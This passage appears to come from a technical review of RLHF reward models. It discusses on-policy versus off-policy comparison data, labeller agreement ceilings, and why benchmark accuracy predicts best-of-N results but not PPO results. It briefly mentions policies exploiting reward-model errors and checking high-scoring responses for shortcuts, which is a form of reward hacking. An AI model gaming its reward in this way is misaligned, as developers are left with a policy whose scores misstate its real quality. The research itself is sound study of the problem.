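Held-out accuracy rises by 8.4 points, although the second reward model is worse at judging the summaries it will score during training. Nearly half of the rise would appear even if the reward model hadn't changed, because the second test contains more of the easier pairs. Testing both reward models on one shared set removes that effect, but the second model still scores higher whenever other models' pairs make up more than about 29% of the set.

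*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument, that a fixed collection of responses cannot in general determine how well a language model does on its own responses.

### Measurements that can reveal a bad mix

| Measurement | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs from the current policy | A few hundred labels per check | Behaviour the policy hasn't reached |
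| Accuracy on pairs from the updated policy | The same, plus an update | Good behaviour that the reward model underrates |
| Likelihood of the labelled trajectories under the current policy | Computation only | Whether the scores are right |
| Ensemble disagreement on new samples | Training several reward models | Mistakes that all of them share |
| True quality of a policy trained on the reward model | A full training run and independent judges | The cause of a poor result |

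Accuracy on fresh pairs is the most direct measurement, but small samples make it noisy. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 2.3 points. About 670 pairs from each of the current and updated policies are needed for a 5-point fall in accuracy between them to equal two standard errors.

Fresh accuracies also need a ceiling, because labellers make mistakes. If two people label the same pair independently and each is right with probability $c$, they agree with probability

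$$a = c^2 + (1-c)^2$$

Agreement of 68% implies $c = 0.8$, so even a perfect reward model would match only 80% of single labels. If some pairs are harder than others, the true ceiling is below 80%. The ceiling can also drop as the policy improves and its responses become closer in quality. A fall in accuracy from 72% to 66% is weak evidence of missing coverage if the ceiling has fallen from 80% to 74%.

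A developer can test the next policy before relying on it by running a trial update, labelling samples from the updated policy and then discarding it. This catches overrated behaviour just as the policy starts to use it, but misses underrated behaviour.

The likelihood check, which Hu and colleagues used to show that PEBBLE's queries were stale, needs no labels. For language models, the total log-probability of a response depends heavily on its length, so it makes sense to compare per-token averages, using the policy's own new responses as the reference. A low likelihood is expected for trajectories that the developer chose for their novelty, but it is a warning sign for comparisons that the developer had been counting as in-distribution.

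Disagreement between reward models is more useful for choosing which responses to label for testing than as a test in itself, because Bukharin and colleagues learned little from it about ordinary responses.

Training a policy is the only measurement that covers everything, but it takes by far the most compute. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to score an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a benchmark, but two days on 16 processors for each reinforcement learning run. The result also depends on who judges the policy. In the medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues, only the win rate was better with Gemini's responses added.

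Evaluating a trained policy also requires the right baselines. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) compares a reward model that learns from the policy's new responses with one that never changes and one that continues training on old comparisons. The last baseline helps separate the benefit of new responses from the benefit of more training.

### How well static tests predict results

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured how far accuracy falls when the comparisons come from a different dataset than the training data. They trained explicit reward models, and the implicit ones that DPO produces, from three base models on each of three datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy fell from 76.6% on held-out pairs to 66.3% on other datasets for the explicit models, and from 76.7% to 63.5% for the implicit ones.

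Held-out accuracy barely showed this difference. Lin and colleagues report that the explicit model was better in 52.4% of the held-out tests but in 95.2% of the tests on other datasets. When Gemma-7B was trained on Anthropic's comparisons, a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the implicit model (75.3% against 71.7%), which was less accurate on other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

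Unlike a policy update, switching datasets changes the prompts, responses and labellers all at once. Lin and colleagues simulated an update more closely by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts and generating new responses with Llama 3 models, one of which had been through repeated DPO. The explicit reward model again did better.

Both kinds of reward model also labeled new responses during two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The explicit model also had the higher held-out accuracy in that setting, so this result doesn't show that accuracy on other datasets is the better predictor.

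*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in reward models trained on another model's labels. A small model learned from a dataset's original labels, then labelled more pairs for a larger one. With HelpSteer3 as the dataset, the larger Llama model scored 75.7% on held-out pairs but only 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. A variant that encouraged confident predictions scored lower on held-out pairs (71.9%) but higher on Anthropic's (61.0%).

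These experiments also help separate the effect of bad labels from that of unsuitable data. On Anthropic's comparisons, a Llama model scored 72.64% when trained on that dataset's original labels, 60.98% when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, and 54.42% when trained on the small model's labels for HelpSteer3. Of the 18.22-point shortfall, 11.66 points therefore come from using a different dataset and 6.56 from using worse labels.

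Changing the dataset lowered scores by 5.22 points on average across all pairs of datasets. Worse labels lowered them by between 0.23 and 2.83 points, depending on the training method. The smallest drop came with Le and colleagues' method, which keeps the reward model's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. The datasets also differ in their labelling rules, so the 5.22 points aren't purely the effect of unfamiliar responses. No experiment trained a policy with reinforcement learning.

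How well a benchmark predicts usefulness depends on what the reward model is for. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model picks the best of N responses and the policy doesn't change. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave better best-of-N results in code and mathematics. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results.

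The relationship did not hold when 17 reward models were used to train the same Tülu 3 policy with PPO. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward model's base and comparisons | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base, Tülu and Skywork data | 3 | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tülu base, Tülu data | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
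| Tülu base, Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base, both datasets | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Llama Instruct base, Tülu data | 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu base, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Tülu data mixes some of the policy's own responses with those of many other models, while Skywork's comparisons come from existing public datasets. Adding Skywork's data raised the average benchmark score from 57.4 to 67.1, yet the trained policies averaged 60.0 with it and 60.1 without it. The training settings also varied between runs, but a developer tuning the mix on the benchmark would have seen a large gain even though the policies did not improve.

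Using only Skywork's data made the policy worse. Malik and colleagues attribute this to prompts that don't match those used in PPO, but the responses differ too. Switching the base model to Llama Instruct while keeping the Tülu data also made the policy worse, so both the data and the model family seem to matter. The comparison lacks a Llama-based reward model trained on Skywork's data alone. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how soon quality would decline with more training.

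One likely reason for the difference between best-of-N and PPO is that PPO can move much further from the starting policy, into behaviour where the reward model's errors are different. Choosing among 16 responses can raise the KL divergence from that policy to at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8.

Newer reward models that write out a judgement have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compares two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which score similarly on three benchmarks. The reward kept rising in both training runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) also concludes that accuracy may not match performance in use, and recommends tests closer to the intended use.

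### Which errors matter

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but training doesn't. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training, in which a response affects the update in proportion to its probability. Suppose the reward model is wrong only on a set of responses $Z$, by at most $\Delta$. After training for any time up to $T$, the resulting policy differs from one trained on the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any event, provided that

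$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\pi_0(Z)$ is the starting policy's probability of producing a response in $Z$, and $B$ is the largest length of the vectors that describe the responses. With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the set can have a probability of about 1 in 1,500 when $T = 0.5$, but only 1 in 220,000 when $T = 1$.

A reward model's errors on behaviour that the policy is very unlikely to produce do little harm in a short update, which is a reason to test the reward model on the policy's own samples. This guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so a long update needs wider coverage. The proof assumes a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients.

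The direction of an error also matters. Shang and colleagues show that a response scored below the policy's average generally doesn't gain probability, so a wrong score in that range is usually harmless unless the response is one of the best available. They built accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually correlated better with the quality of the trained policy than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

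### Choosing a remedy

These results suggest a diagnostic procedure. The procedure as a whole is an inference, since none of the experiments tested it.

1. Split held-out accuracy by source: pairs of the policy's responses, pairs from elsewhere, and crossing pairs.
2. Label new pairs from the current policy, and have a second person label some of them to estimate the ceiling.
3. Run a trial update and do the same for the updated policy. Include some of its highest-scoring responses, and some pairs that set an old response against a new one.
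4. Compare how far accuracy falls below the ceiling on each set.

| Pattern | Suggested remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large shortfall on the current policy, small on other sources | More on-policy labels | Tested in control tasks by Hu and colleagues; one small language-model test by Zhang and colleagues |
| Small shortfall now, large after the update | Novel labels near the new behaviour, or fresh labels sooner | Inference |
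| Small shortfall within each source, large on crossing pairs | More crossing pairs | Inference from the Bradley–Terry model |
| Labellers often disagree with each other | Clearer instructions or several labels per pair | Inference |
| Labellers agree, but the shortfall is large everywhere | More labels of every kind, or a better base model | Inference |
| Small shortfalls, but a poor trained policy | Check high-scoring responses for shortcuts, and use a base model from the policy's family | Failures observed by Tien and colleagues and Malik and colleagues; the remedy is partly inference |

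Labellers may also disagree because the two responses are equally good, in which case clearer instructions won't help. To find out how much label quality matters, a developer can have experts carefully relabel a few hundred training pairs, then fit one reward model to the careful labels and another to the ordinary labels for the same pairs. If both models do equally badly on the policy's new responses, the developer needs different pairs. This test adapts the comparison by Le and colleagues and is untested for this purpose.

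A developer can check $w$ by removing a small number of on-policy labels, refitting the reward model and measuring how much worse it performs, then restoring those labels and repeating the test with the same number of out-of-distribution labels. At the best value of $w$, both removals reduce performance equally. If removing on-policy labels reduces it more, $w$ is too high.

In the earlier example with 100 kinds of behaviour, one allocation puts 300 labels on current kinds and 100 on the 12 nearby ones. If the errors before and after the update are weighted equally, removing 40 labels from the current kinds raises the average error by 0.006, while removing 40 from the nearby kinds raises it by 0.025. The share of labels on nearby kinds should therefore rise above 0.25, which agrees with the best value of 0.41 calculated earlier.

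This check measures the value of the out-of-distribution labels a developer already has, so it can't show whether a better search would find more useful ones. With real data, the damage from either removal may also be smaller than the test's standard error. The developer would then need more test labels to tell which way to move $w$.
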